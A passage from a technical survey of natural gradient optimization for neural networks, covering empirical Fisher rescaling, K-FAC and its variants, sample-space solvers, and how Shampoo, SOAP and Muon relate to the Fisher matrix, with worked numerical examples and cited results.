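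Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *An Improved Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, explain the distortion through a step's effect on each example. If the gradients of the examples are linearly independent, an undamped step with the empirical Fisher and learning rate η lowers the loss of every example by η, to first order. In the two-weight example above, the reductions are 10 × 0.1 = 1 and 0.1 × 10 = 1. An example that the model already fits well has a small gradient, so reducing its loss by the same amount takes a very long step.

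Their remedy is to make the reduction for each example proportional to ‖r_n‖², the squared gradient of its loss with respect to the network's outputs. This is the reduction that the Gauss-Newton method achieves for squared error. The corresponding matrix is

Σ_n u_n u_nᵀ / ‖r_n‖²,

where u_n is the score at the observed label. Backpropagation already computes r_n, so the extra work is negligible. In the two-weight example, the matrix becomes the identity and the step becomes (10, 0.1), which is the natural gradient. Wu and colleagues prove that the equivalence holds for least squares in general.

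For classification, the rescaled matrix is not the Fisher matrix. For the logistic unit, rescaling turns both 0.01 and 0.81 into 1, which no longer depends on the label but differs from the Fisher value of 0.09. Like the matrix JᵀJ in *Error whitening*, the rescaled matrix omits the output Fisher.

To test the updates on real models, Wu and colleagues score an update δ by

(δᵀFδ)^½ / |δᵀ∇ℓ|,

which is smallest for the exact natural gradient and needs only one product with F. The score ignores the length of the update and measures only its direction. They applied it in 15 settings, in which they fine-tuned a small set of parameters of a pretrained model. These were the language model T5-base on seven language tasks from the GLUE benchmark, with two fine-tuning methods, and an image model on CIFAR-100. LoRA adds small trainable matrices to the weights, and prompt tuning trains only extra input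 vectors.

For most of training, the empirical Fisher scored worse than the plain gradient. The rescaled version scored best, followed by the Monte Carlo estimate with one label. The other two estimates sometimes beat the rescaled version, but only at the start of training. The table shows the model's average test score after training with each method.

| Setting | Adafactor or AdamW, tuned | Gradient descent | Empirical Fisher | One sampled label | Rescaled empirical Fisher |
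|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, prompt tuning | 77.1 | 67.4 | 48.1 | 69.7 | 79.3 |
| T5, LoRA | 80.1 | 77.3 | 63.1 | 76.5 | 79.3 |
| Image model, LoRA | 93.9 | 91.3 | 31.0 | 92.8 | 94.3 |

The rescaled version had the best test result in 10 of the 15 settings and generally the lowest training loss. However, all three estimators used almost no damping, which put the other two at a disadvantage. When Wu and colleagues tuned the damping, the empirical Fisher gave better directions than the plain gradient, and the sampled label came close to the rescaled version. The best damping strength changed a lot between tasks and stages of training, whereas the rescaled version worked with any value near zero. The exact versions of all these methods store a gradient for every example in the batch, which takes a lot of memory, so the tests used fine-tuning with few trainable parameters. Wu and colleagues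 repeated the experiments on a network with 10 million parameters, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, and found the same pattern.

An unbiased estimate of the Fisher matrix can do worse than plain gradient descent, as the sampled label does with LoRA on T5. This is probably because inverting an unbiased estimate gives a biased estimate of the inverse. For the logistic unit with p = 0.9, the correct inverse is 1/0.09, or about 11. One sampled label gives 1/0.01 = 100 nine times out of ten and 1/0.81 = 1.2 otherwise, which averages about 90. Damping of 0.1 lowers the average to 8.3, compared with a correct damped value of 5.3. Averaging the estimate over many examples before inverting it also reduces this bias.

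## Approximations of the Fisher matrix that can be inverted

An optimizer that uses the Fisher matrix has to store it and solve a linear system with it. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, the Fisher block has 10^12 entries, which take up 4 terabytes at 4 bytes each. Inverting the block with standard methods takes on the order of 10^18 operations. The Kronecker product of two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices is the same size as this block, but storing the two matrices takes only 2 million numbers, or 8 megabytes. For L layers of width M, Zhang, Moniri and colleagues (2025), in *On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning*, give the memory as on the order of L²M⁴ for the full matrix, LM⁴ for separate layer blocks and LM² for Kronecker factors. The Kronecker factors therefore need memory of the same order as the weights.

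The table gives rough figures for the 1,000 by 1,000 layer.

| Approximation | What it keeps | Numbers stored | Operations to invert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer block | All entries within the layer | 10^12 | 10^18 |
| Unit-wise | Entries for weights entering the same unit | 10^9 | 10^12 |
| EK-FAC | Eigenvectors of two factors, one eigenvalue per weight | 3 million | about 10^10 |
| K-FAC | Two 1,000 by 1,000 factors | 2 million | 2 × 10^9 |
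| Quasi-diagonal | The diagonal, and each weight's link to its unit's offset | 2 million | a few million |
| Diagonal | One number per weight | 1 million | 1 million |

### Diagonal and unit-wise approximations

The diagonal approximation divides each component of the gradient by that weight's own Fisher information. This corrects differences in scale but ignores correlations. For example, if a linear model with Gaussian outputs has two inputs with mean square 1 and average product 0.99, its Fisher matrix has rows (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1), with eigenvalues 1.99 and 0.01. The diagonal is the identity, so the diagonal method reduces to gradient descent on a problem with condition number 199. Martens and Grosse report that methods with diagonal approximations usually need 10,000 to 100,000 updates where Hessian-free optimization needs about 100, and that they improve little on stochastic gradient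 descent with momentum.

Leaving out the blocks that link layers causes a different error. In the two-weight network with target 12, dividing the gradient by the diagonal of F gives the step (2, 3), the same step that overshot with Newton's method. Either change alone would bring the output from 6 to exactly 12, but together they bring it to 24. Half the step gives 13.5, close to the target. Any method that treats layers separately can overshoot like this, so it has to compensate with a smaller learning rate or stronger damping.

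The unit-wise approximation keeps one block for each unit, containing its incoming weights and its offset. Ollivier's quasi-diagonal method keeps only the diagonal of each block and the entries that link the offset to each weight. These entries give the mean of each input, weighted by the squared backpropagated signal. The method subtracts this mean from the input and divides the resulting gradient component by the input's weighted variance instead of its mean square. Without damping, exchanging 0s and 1s in an input therefore no longer affects training.

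Amari, Karakida and Oizumi (2018), in *Fisher Information and Natural Gradient Learning of Random Deep Networks*, give a theoretical reason for the unit-wise form. They consider a network with wide layers and independent Gaussian random weights, and use a mean-field approximation, which replaces sums over many units by their averages. Under these assumptions, the entries of the Fisher matrix that link different units are of order 1/√M, whether or not the units are in the same layer. The entry for two units in one layer contains a sum of products of their outgoing weights, and these products largely cancel because the weights are independent with mean zero. They also show that if a unit's inputs are independent standard Gaussians, its block is a diagonal matrix plus a matrix of rank 2, which has an explicit inverse.

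The theorem is about individual entries, and Amari and colleagues warn that the inverse of the simplified matrix is not a good approximation of the true inverse, because the neglected entries are small but very numerous. They illustrate this with the identity plus an n × n random matrix whose entries are of order 1/√n. The random matrix has eigenvalues of order 1 however large n is, so it can change the inverse by as much as the identity contributes. They justify their method only for random networks, but they expect it to work in training because Ollivier's method has performed well.

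### Deriving K-FAC

K-FAC starts from the exact Fisher block of a layer, derived earlier:

F_(l,l) = E[ (a_(l-1) a_(l-1)ᵀ) ⊗ (g_l g_lᵀ) ].

Its main step is to replace the average of the Kronecker product by the Kronecker product of the averages:

F_(l,l) ≈ A ⊗ G, with A = E[a_(l-1) a_(l-1)ᵀ] and G = E[g_l g_lᵀ].

A contains the average products of pairs of the layer's inputs, and G contains the average products of pairs of backpropagated signals. For each pair of weights, K-FAC treats the product of the two inputs as statistically independent of the product of the two signals.

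K-FAC's assumption that a layer's inputs are independent of its backpropagated signals is usually false. For example, a logistic unit with one weight and an offset might predict p = 0.5 at x = 1 and p = 0.9 at x = 3, with the two inputs equally common. The mean square of the signal is p(1 - p), which is 0.25 at x = 1 and 0.09 at x = 3. The exact Fisher information of the weight is (1 × 0.25 + 9 × 0.09)/2 = 0.53. K-FAC multiplies the mean squared input, A = 5, by the mean squared signal, G = 0.17, to get 0.85. This is 60% too large, because the unit is more certain at the larger input, where the signal is smaller.

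Martens and Grosse express the error for each pair of weights through third- and fourth-order cumulants, statistics that are zero if the inputs and signals are jointly Gaussian. In their test on a small tanh network partly trained on shrunken MNIST digits, the error summed over the middle four layers was 2,894, and the cumulants gave an upper bound of 4,135. They don't argue that inputs and signals should be close to Gaussian, and claim only that the approximation captures the coarse structure of the matrix.

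The Kronecker form makes inversion easy because of two identities. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the product of the inverses, A⁻¹ ⊗ G⁻¹. Multiplying this by the stacked columns of a matrix V gives the stacked columns of G⁻¹VA⁻¹. With V as the gradient for the layer's weights, the update is

W_l ← W_l - η G⁻¹ (∇_W ℓ) A⁻¹.

No step requires the 10^12 entries. For the two correlated inputs above, A has rows (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1) and G is 1, so K-FAC computes the exact natural gradient. In general, A⁻¹ corrects for correlations and scale differences among the inputs, and G⁻¹ does the same for the signals. Martens and Grosse prove that, without damping, the K-FAC update doesn't change under any invertible linear transformation of a layer's inputs or pre-activations, including shifting the inputs by a constant.

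Martens and Grosse also argue that ignoring interactions between layers causes less error in the inverse of the Fisher matrix than in the matrix itself. The Fisher matrix is the covariance of the score, and each row of an inverse covariance matrix contains, up to scaling, the coefficients for predicting one entry from all the others. The best predictors of one weight's score are probably other weights in the same layer, followed by those in adjacent layers. The inverse should therefore be approximately block-tridiagonal, with non-zero blocks only for the same or adjacent layers, as it was in their example network. Keeping only the diagonal blocks gave a rather poor approximation of the matrix but a reasonably good one of its inverse. They also developed a version of K-FAC that keeps the tridiagonal blocks, which is more accurate but more complicated. *Analysis and Comparison of Two-Level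 KFAC Methods for Training Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a method by Tselepidis and colleagues that adds a coarse correction to the inverse for interactions between whole layers.

### Running averages, delayed inversion and damping

The ordinary forward pass supplies the inputs for A. G requires another backward pass, with labels sampled from the model's own predictions. Martens and Grosse found that one label per input and an eighth of each batch were enough.

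They combine the estimates from successive batches in a running average, which after the first 20 updates keeps 95% of the old value and adds 5% of the new one. The factors therefore reflect roughly the last 20 batches. The size of A and G doesn't depend on how much data goes into them, so using more data doesn't slow the inversion.

Inverting the factors takes on the order of M³ operations per layer, which can exceed the work for the gradient if the batch is smaller than the layer width. Martens and Grosse therefore recompute the inverses only every 20 updates. The curvature changes slowly enough, especially late in training, that this makes the updates only modestly worse. They estimate that, with these savings, the forward and backward passes for one update take about 1.7 times as much computation as those for an ordinary gradient, not counting the matrix operations.

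Damping is more difficult. Adding τI to A ⊗ G produces a sum of two Kronecker products, which the simple inversion formula doesn't cover. Martens and Grosse instead split the damping between the factors:

(A + π√τ I) ⊗ (G + (√τ/π) I),

where π² is the average eigenvalue of A divided by that of G. Multiplying this out gives A ⊗ G + τI and two unwanted cross terms. Suppose the average eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01 and τ is 0.0001. Then π is 10, and the method adds 0.1 to A and 0.001 to G. In a direction where A has eigenvalue 1 and G has eigenvalue 0, the exact damped value is 0.0001 but the split version gives 1.1 × 0.001 = 0.0011, which is 11 times as much.

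Martens and Grosse introduced the split to save computation, and were surprised that it often worked better than exact damping. The usual damping never gave updates as good as those of methods based on the exact Fisher matrix. They suggest that τ has to be large to compensate for the errors in K-FAC, and that a large τ obscures the small eigenvalues. Weaker damping reduces the number of steps but makes training less stable, according to *Hamilton-Zero* (2026), which describes a neural network pretrained with K-FAC to represent the ground states of quantum systems.

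K-FAC also corrects the length of its step with the exact Fisher matrix. If Δ is the proposed update, the final one is αΔ, with

α = -∇ℓᵀΔ / (ΔᵀFΔ + τ‖Δ‖²),

which minimizes the damped quadratic approximation of the loss along Δ. This takes only one product of F with a vector. In a test on an MNIST autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, the uncorrected update did not reduce the loss at all unless the damping was very strong. With the correction, much weaker damping worked and each update made more progress. Momentum uses the same idea, by choosing α and the weight of the previous update together.

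### Convolutions and attention

A convolution or an attention layer applies each weight matrix at R positions, and its exact block is a double sum over pairs of positions. *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures*, the 2023 paper by Eschenhagen and colleagues, describes two ways to reduce this sum to a single Kronecker product:

- The "expand" version treats every position as a separate example. A is the average of a_r a_rᵀ over inputs and positions, and G is the sum of g_r g_rᵀ over positions, averaged over inputs.
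- The "reduce" version first combines the positions of each input. A uses the mean of a_r over positions, and G uses the sum of g_r.

"Expand" and "reduce" are each exact for one version of the earlier shared-weight network, with inputs 1 and 2 at its two positions. If the network makes a separate prediction at each position, with independent noise, the Fisher information is 5. "Expand" gives A = (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 and G = 1 + 1 = 2, whose product is 5, whereas "reduce" gives 2.25 × 2 = 4.5. If the network instead adds the two results into one prediction, the Fisher information is 9. The signals at the two positions are then equal, so "reduce" gives 1.5² × 2² = 9, while "expand" still gives 5.

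"Expand" therefore suits language models that predict a token at every position, and "reduce" suits image classifiers that pool all positions into one prediction. The same theory covers attention layers, because their query, key and value matrices are linear layers applied to each token. For a convolution, a_r is the patch of the image under the filter at position r. The original extension of K-FAC to convolutions, *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers* (2016), is an "expand" method, since it neglects correlations between signals at different positions. K-FAC also works well in networks with average pooling, where this assumption fails.

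### Better eigenvalues, better factors and faster inverses

George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, improve K-FAC by correcting its eigenvalues, a method known as EK-FAC. The eigenvectors of A ⊗ G are the Kronecker products of the eigenvectors of A and G, and its eigenvalues are the products of theirs. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors but replaces each eigenvalue with the average squared component of the score along that eigenvector. If u and v are eigenvectors of A and G, K-FAC uses

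E[(uᵀa)²] × E[(vᵀg)²], and EK-FAC uses E[(uᵀa)² (vᵀg)²].

In the basis of these eigenvectors, the new values are the diagonal of the exact block. The correction removes all the error on the diagonal and leaves the off-diagonal error unchanged, so EK-FAC is always at least as close to the block as K-FAC, measured by the sum of squared errors. For the logistic weight above, it restores the value 0.53. Computing the eigenvectors requires a decomposition that takes a lot of computation, but an optimizer can update the eigenvalues between decompositions with little computation. George and colleagues report faster optimization than K-FAC on several architectures.

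The eigenvectors can be wrong too, because averaging inputs and signals separately doesn't give the best Kronecker product. *DyKAF* (Yudin, Grishina et al., 2025) uses a known result to get closer to the best one. Rearranging the entries of any Kronecker product in a certain way gives a matrix of rank 1, so finding the closest Kronecker product means finding the closest rank-1 matrix. DyKAF updates this rank-1 approximation with every new gradient. It weights the new gradient's contribution to one factor by the current value of the other, whereas Shampoo, a related optimizer, updates its two factors independently.

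On simulated random gradients for a 32 by 32 layer, DyKAF's error was almost the same as that of the best possible Kronecker product and far below Shampoo's. Yudin and colleagues report that DyKAF outperformed existing optimizers in both pretraining and fine-tuning language models. DyKAF approximates the sum, over training steps, of the outer product of the mini-batch gradient with itself. This matrix is computed from the observed labels, and the gradients of different examples are averaged before the product is taken, so a more accurate approximation of it is not necessarily closer to the Fisher matrix.

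Dash, Abdi and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularized Natural Gradients*, reduce the work of inverting K-FAC's factors. They reuse the inverses for several steps, and compute them using only matrix multiplications, which suit GPUs. Starting from a rough guess X for the inverse of A, they repeat

X ← X (3I - 3AX + (AX)²).

Each repetition cubes the error I - AX. If A is 2 and the first guess X is 0.25, the error falls from 0.5 to 0.125 and then to about 0.002. If the damping changes before the next inversion, they correct the old inverse to first order instead of recomputing it. Their methods also penalize large gradients, in one variant by scaling each factor's damping with its largest eigenvalue. They report faster training and better generalization than K-FAC and AdamW on image and language benchmarks. These gains come from the regularization and the inversion method together.

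### Conjugate gradients

Hessian-free optimization solves (F + τI)δ = -∇ℓ without approximating F, using the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of F with vectors. The method builds the solution one direction at a time, choosing each so that a step along it doesn't undo earlier progress in minimizing the quadratic approximation of the loss. In exact arithmetic, it finishes in at most as many steps as F has distinct eigenvalues. In practice, it stops much earlier, with an approximate solution.

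Martens and Grosse give two main reasons why few people use conjugate gradients with the exact F. Each update needs hundreds of products, and F must stay fixed throughout the update. Because F is fixed, the method sees much less data than stochastic gradient descent in the same time. It also can't keep a running average over past batches, because the exact matrix has no compact summary. They add that on some quadratics with very spread-out eigenvalues, conjugate gradients have no advantage over well-tuned momentum.

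K-FAC is related to this method. With the exact rescaling described above, its update equals a single conjugate gradient step preconditioned by its approximation of F. Martens and Grosse also tried taking more steps, which worked reasonably well but relied more on the noisy estimate of F from one batch.

### Solving the system in sample space

An estimate of the Fisher matrix from n scores has rank at most n, and if n is much smaller than P, one can replace the P by P system with an n by n one. Let U be the P by n matrix whose columns are the scores divided by √n, so that the estimate is UUᵀ. Then

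(UUᵀ + τI)⁻¹ U = U (UᵀU + τI)⁻¹.

To see why, note that (UUᵀ + τI)U and U(UᵀU + τI) both equal UUᵀU + τU, and multiply by the two inverses. If the gradient is a combination of the same columns, ∇ℓ = Uv, the damped natural gradient step is

δ = -U (UᵀU + τI)⁻¹ v.

If it isn't, for instance because the Fisher estimate uses sampled labels and the gradient uses observed ones, the Woodbury formula gives

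δ = -(1/τ) [ ∇ℓ - U (UᵀU + τI)⁻¹ Uᵀ∇ℓ ].

In the two-weight network, U is the column (3, 2) and UᵀU is the single number 13. With damping 1 and v = -6, the step is (6/14)(3, 2), or (1.286, 0.857), as before.

Computing UᵀU takes on the order of n²P operations, and inverting it takes n³. For a million weights and 1,000 scores, these come to about 10^12 and 10^9 operations, compared with 10^18 for inverting F directly. Storing U would take 4 gigabytes, but this can be avoided because each score in a layer is a Kronecker product, so the inner product of two of them is (aᵀa')(gᵀg'). With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, this takes about 2,000 multiplications instead of a million. The method gives an exact natural gradient step for its estimate of F, but it can't easily average over past batches, because every old score it keeps enlarges the system.

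Physicists use this method to find the lowest-energy state of a quantum system. A neural network represents the wave function, which assigns a number to each configuration of the system, and the squared absolute value of that number gives the configuration's probability. Physicists call the natural gradient "stochastic reconfiguration" and the sample-space version minSR. If the wave function is positive, it is the square root of the probability, so its log-derivative is half the score and the matrix in stochastic reconfiguration is a quarter of the Fisher matrix. The samples come from the model, so there is no choice between labels drawn from the model and observed labels, and the energy gradient is always a combination of the same columns.

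Attar and colleagues applied minSR to recurrent networks, which others had reported to be unstable under such methods. With damping and other simple regularization, and only a few hundred samples on one GPU, minSR beat Adam on two one-dimensional problems and roughly matched it on two problems in two dimensions. *Tracking large chemical reaction networks and rare events by neural networks* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the sample-space method to follow the probabilities of molecule counts in a reacting mixture. The program ran 5 to 22 times as fast as its predecessor, which used stochastic gradient descent. The network architecture also changed, so the natural gradient accounts for only part of the speedup.

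### Why K-FAC can beat the exact natural gradient

The sample-space method made it possible to compare K-FAC with the exact step it is meant to approximate. Benzing (2022), in *Gradient Descent on Neurons and its Link to Approximate Second-Order Optimization*, trained a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, and tuned each method separately. K-FAC reached a training loss 10 to 20 times lower than natural gradient descent with the Fisher matrix estimated from each batch. He then tested possible explanations in turn:

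- **More data.** K-FAC averages its factors over many batches. Restricting it to the same batch as the natural gradient didn't remove its advantage, and neither did giving the natural gradient up to 4,000 images for its Fisher estimate.
- **Noise.** He cut the training set to 1,000 images and computed the gradient, the Fisher matrix and the inverse exactly. The natural gradient then clearly beat gradient descent with momentum, but K-FAC beat both.
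- **Ignoring links between layers.** In a network with one layer there are no such links, and K-FAC still won. It also won against the natural gradient with exact layer blocks in a three-layer network.
- **Damping.** With ordinary damping in place of the split version, K-FAC did no better than stochastic gradient descent.

Results were similar on MNIST, on autoencoders and on a residual network for CIFAR-10. Since the exact version does worse, the split damping must help for some reason other than making K-FAC a better approximation of the natural gradient.

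Benzing's explanation is that K-FAC approximates gradient descent on the units' pre-activations instead of on the weights. Suppose we want a weight change that moves each pre-activation s_l against its own gradient, for every example at once. This is a least-squares problem, and with a penalty on the size of the weight change its solution is

ΔW = -η (∇_W ℓ) (A + λI)⁻¹,

which is the K-FAC update without G. For example, take a unit with two training inputs, (10, 0) and (0, 1), and a loss gradient of 1 with respect to its pre-activation on both. A step of ordinary gradient descent lowers the pre-activation by 100η on the first and η on the second. The new update, without the penalty, lowers it by η on both. Benzing calls the method FOOF. Its preconditioner doesn't depend on the loss or its derivatives, so he classes it as a first-order method.

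Split damping adds a multiple of the identity, λI, to G. As λ grows, G + λI approaches a multiple of the identity, and K-FAC approaches FOOF. In Benzing's measurements, split damping made K-FAC's updates much more similar to FOOF's. He also removed G from the updates during a K-FAC training run and rescaled them to the length of the K-FAC updates, and the loss on the current batch fell by as much or more. Used on its own, FOOF usually trained faster than K-FAC, and each update took about two thirds as long. K-FAC did slightly better overall on the autoencoders.

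Benzing notes that his tests measure training loss, not generalization, and use a constant learning rate and constant damping for every method. Martens and Grosse adapt the damping throughout training and consider this essential for powerful second-order methods, so an exact natural gradient with well-adapted damping could still catch up. Benzing also notes that he found no meaningful comparison of K-FAC with Hessian-free optimization, which uses such damping.

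Two later papers accept his measurements but not necessarily his explanation. *Analysis and Comparison of Two-Level KFAC Methods for Training Deep Neural Networks* calls the explanation heuristic and suggests it may not convince readers. Zhang and colleagues confirm, on small models, that full second-order methods converge much more slowly and less stably than K-FAC, and argue that K-FAC's success doesn't come from approximating the Fisher matrix.

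Their own explanation is based on what the first layer learns in two-layer networks whose inputs are correlated or have unequal variances. In one problem, the targets depend on the inputs only through a few linear combinations, which the first layer has to find. Stochastic gradient descent can be very slow to find them even if the variances differ only mildly, and its speed also depends on how well-conditioned the problem is. Correcting these faults directly leads to an update that has the same factors as K-FAC and converges at a rate that doesn't depend on the condition number. In the other problem, the target is a function of a single linear combination of the inputs, and gradient descent fails to learn useful features unless the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances. Adam's diagonal scaling and batch normalization, which standardizes each unit's activations, help only a little.

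Zhang and colleagues agree with Benzing that A is important, since they also allow the identity in place of G where G plays no significant role. Their proofs assume that training updates the two layers alternately, on fresh data each time, so they don't establish how much the same effect contributes in deep networks.

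## Shampoo, SOAP and Muon compared with the natural gradient

The optimizers that train today's largest models are further from the natural gradient than K-FAC. They use only the gradient of each weight matrix, which training computes anyway, while K-FAC also needs each layer's inputs and backpropagated signals. Muon is the most common of the new optimizers. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026) reports that Muon now trains the weight matrices of most leading open mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 use it, while Nemotron 3 Ultra still uses AdamW. Shampoo, an older, related optimizer, won one track of the AlgoPerf optimizer competition.

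### The four update rules

Let D be the mini-batch gradient of one weight matrix, with a row for each output unit and a column for each input, and let D̄ be its running average, which provides momentum. Leaving out small stabilizing constants, the updates are:

- Adam divides each entry by its own root mean square, ΔW = -η D̄ / √v, where v is the running average of the squared entries of D. AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step.
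- Shampoo keeps running averages L of DDᵀ and R of DᵀD, and computes ΔW = -η L^(-p) D̄ R^(-p). The original version has p = 1/4, and many later ones have p = 1/2.
- SOAP computes the eigenvectors Q_L and Q_R of L and R, rotates the gradient into their basis, runs Adam there and rotates back, so ΔW = -η Q_L Adam(Q_Lᵀ D Q_R) Q_Rᵀ. It is to Shampoo what EK-FAC is to K-FAC.
- Muon writes the momentum as D̄ = UΣVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1 and Σ is diagonal and holds the singular values. It then drops Σ, so ΔW = -η UVᵀ.

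Suppose D has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), with singular values 3 and 1, and no optimizer uses running averages. Adam then keeps only the signs of the entries, so it steps along the all-ones matrix, which has singular values 2 and 0 and no component in the weaker direction. Muon steps along the identity matrix, which moves equally far in both directions. Shampoo with p = 1/4 and SOAP also give the identity here, so they differ from Muon only in what they average over time.

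Muon avoids computing the singular value decomposition by repeatedly applying a polynomial to D̄, a method known as Newton–Schulz iteration, which pushes every singular value towards 1. The resulting values are only roughly 1. With the coefficients of the original method, a singular value of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one iteration, 0.99 after two and 0.71 after three.

### Where they depart from the Fisher matrix

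Let d be the vector formed by stacking the entries of D. Adam, Shampoo and SOAP all approximate the average of d dᵀ over training steps and apply its inverse square root. K-FAC instead approximates the Fisher matrix and applies its full inverse.

| Method | Labels | What it squares | Structure it keeps | Power of the inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-FAC | Sampled from the model | Single-example signals and inputs | Kronecker product | 1 |
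| Adam | Observed | Mini-batch gradient | Diagonal | 1/2 |
| Shampoo | Observed | Mini-batch gradient | Kronecker product | 1/2 |
| SOAP | Observed | Mini-batch gradient | Kronecker eigenvectors, one eigenvalue per weight | 1/2 |
| Muon | Observed | Momentum | One Kronecker factor | 1/2 |

Observed labels have the weaknesses of the empirical Fisher, and averaging the gradients of a batch before squaring makes them worse. Morwani, Shapira and colleagues (2024), in *A New Perspective on Shampoo's Preconditioner*, explain why. With labels from the model, averaging first does no harm. The scores have mean zero, so the cross terms between examples vanish on average, and the squared batch gradient times the batch size B is still an unbiased estimate of the Fisher matrix. With observed labels, the average gradient μ is not zero, and the same calculation gives

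E[u uᵀ] + (B - 1) μμᵀ,

where u is the gradient for a single example. Take a logistic unit with x = 1 that predicts p = 0.9 when 80% of the observed labels are 1. The Fisher information is 0.09. The average squared gradient is 0.17 and the average gradient has size 0.1, so a batch of 256 gives 0.17 + 255 × 0.01 = 2.72, which is 30 times too large. In a matrix, this error stretches the estimate along the average gradient and so shortens the step in the direction that matters most. Morwani and colleagues measured the effect on real networks. With single examples, observed labels gave a surprisingly good approximation of the Gauss-Newton matrix throughout training, but with batches of 256 the approximation deteriorated.

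The square root comes from AdaGrad, an earlier optimizer that divides by the root of the accumulated squared gradients. The root corrects only part of the spread in curvature. For the linear model with curvatures 100 and 1, the exact inverse reaches the minimum in one step. The inverse root leaves curvatures of 10 and 1, so cutting the error tenfold takes about 12 steps, compared with 115 for gradient descent. But the root also keeps the steps from growing as the gradient shrinks, as it does in Adam.

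### How close Shampoo's Kronecker product is to the best one

For a single example, D is g aᵀ, up to sign, where a is the layer's input and g is the backpropagated signal. Shampoo's two statistics are ‖a‖² g gᵀ and ‖g‖² a aᵀ. These are K-FAC's factors with each example weighted by the squared length of the other vector. This weighting retains some of the dependence between inputs and signals that K-FAC omits.

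The earlier logistic unit with a weight and an offset shows the benefit. It predicts 0.5 at x = 1 and 0.9 at x = 3. The exact Fisher information of its weight is 0.53, whereas K-FAC gives 0.85. With the offset included, ‖a‖² is 2 at the first input and 10 at the second, and the mean squares of g are 0.25 and 0.09. L is therefore (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.7, and the entry of R for the weight is 0.53. Multiplying L by this entry and dividing by the trace of L, which is also 0.7, gives exactly 0.53.

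Morwani and colleagues prove a more general result. They use the same rearrangement as DyKAF, which turns the search for the closest Kronecker product into a rank-1 approximation. Power iteration finds that approximation by repeating

L ← E[D R Dᵀ], R ← E[Dᵀ L D],

where each update uses the previous value of the other factor. Starting from identity matrices, the first step gives L = E[DDᵀ] and R = E[DᵀD], which are Shampoo's statistics. If the target is itself a Kronecker product, this single step recovers it up to scale.

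One step of power iteration need not be enough in general, but the identity is a good starting point. The best Kronecker factors are positive semidefinite, and among positive semidefinite matrices, the identity has the largest guaranteed overlap with all the others. The other singular directions generally have eigenvalues of both signs, so their overlap with the identity partly cancels. On several datasets and architectures, the result after one step was very close to the best Kronecker product, for both the Gauss-Newton matrix and AdaGrad's matrix. In vision transformers, however, the gap was sometimes larger, and even the best Kronecker product sometimes fit much worse than in other architectures.

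The original derivation of Shampoo used L^(1/2) and R^(1/2), not L and R, to bound AdaGrad's matrix from above, up to a constant. Taking the inverse square root of that bound gives p = 1/4, while taking it of the better approximation gives p = 1/2. Yudin and colleagues prove that the bound becomes looser as the gradients of different steps point in more varied directions. Morwani and colleagues add that this hardly affects training speed in practice, because users already tune p.

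### The best fit depends on how one measures error

A sum of squared errors is a questionable measure for a matrix that the optimizer will invert, because it is dominated by the largest eigenvalues, while inversion is most sensitive to the smallest. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Bregman Divergences Shape Shampoo*, compare it with three alternatives. Each measure corresponds to a number q, and its best factors satisfy

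L = E[D R^(q-1) Dᵀ] / tr(R^q), R = E[Dᵀ L^(q-1) D] / tr(L^q),

where tr is the trace. The squared error has q = 2. With q = 1, the von Neumann divergence, R^(q-1) is the identity, so Shampoo's ordinary statistics are an exact solution up to scale. With q = 0, the measure is the KL divergence between two Gaussians that have these matrices as covariances. The fourth measure, with q = 1/2, reproduces the objective of another optimizer, PSGD.

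The KL measure penalizes underestimates more heavily, with a penalty of 6.7 for an eigenvalue that the fit makes ten times too small and 1.4 for one that it makes ten times too large. The squared error instead penalizes the overestimate 100 times as much as the underestimate. It also weights the same relative error 10,000 times as heavily for an eigenvalue of 100 as for an eigenvalue of 1.

Liu and colleagues argue that underestimated eigenvalues are the main danger. They trained a small GPT-2 language model and collected 20,480 gradients for each of several weight matrices with 16,384 entries. Even with more gradients than entries, the small eigenvalues were far too low when checked against separate gradients. Even with the square root, an eigenvalue that is 100 times too small makes the step along its eigenvector ten times too long. The KL fit partly cancels this error because it tends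 to overestimate.

They then trained 12-layer GPT-2 models of five widths for 5,100 updates with each version of Shampoo. The table gives the final validation loss for three of the widths.

| Measure used for the fit | Width 256 | Width 768 | Width 1,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error (q = 2) | 3.828 | 3.399 | 3.311 |
| Von Neumann (q = 1) | 3.757 | 3.288 | 3.097 |
| Square root (q = 1/2) | 3.745 | 3.266 | 3.082 |
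| KL (q = 0) | 3.748 | 3.266 | 3.076 |

Each entry is a single run, so the differences between the last two rows may be noise, but the gap between them and the squared-error results is much too large to be noise. A method can therefore come closer to its target matrix by the usual measure and still train worse. DyKAF's good results with the squared error are consistent with this, because DyKAF takes only the eigenvectors from its fit and estimates the eigenvalues separately, as SOAP does.

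### Muon as curvature or as a choice of norm

Muon has two competing explanations. In the first, it is a simplified Shampoo. If Shampoo with p = 1/4 uses only the current gradient, its update is

(DDᵀ)^(-1/4) D (DᵀD)^(-1/4) = UVᵀ,

because each of the two outer factors removes half of the singular values. Muon applies the same operation to the momentum. Several papers go further and treat Muon as an approximate second-order method. *The Newton-Muon Optimizer* (2026) interprets the orthogonalization as an implicit multiplication by the inverse curvature on the output side, while Yu, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP*, describe Muon as a square-root natural gradient step with a Fisher factor on the input side.

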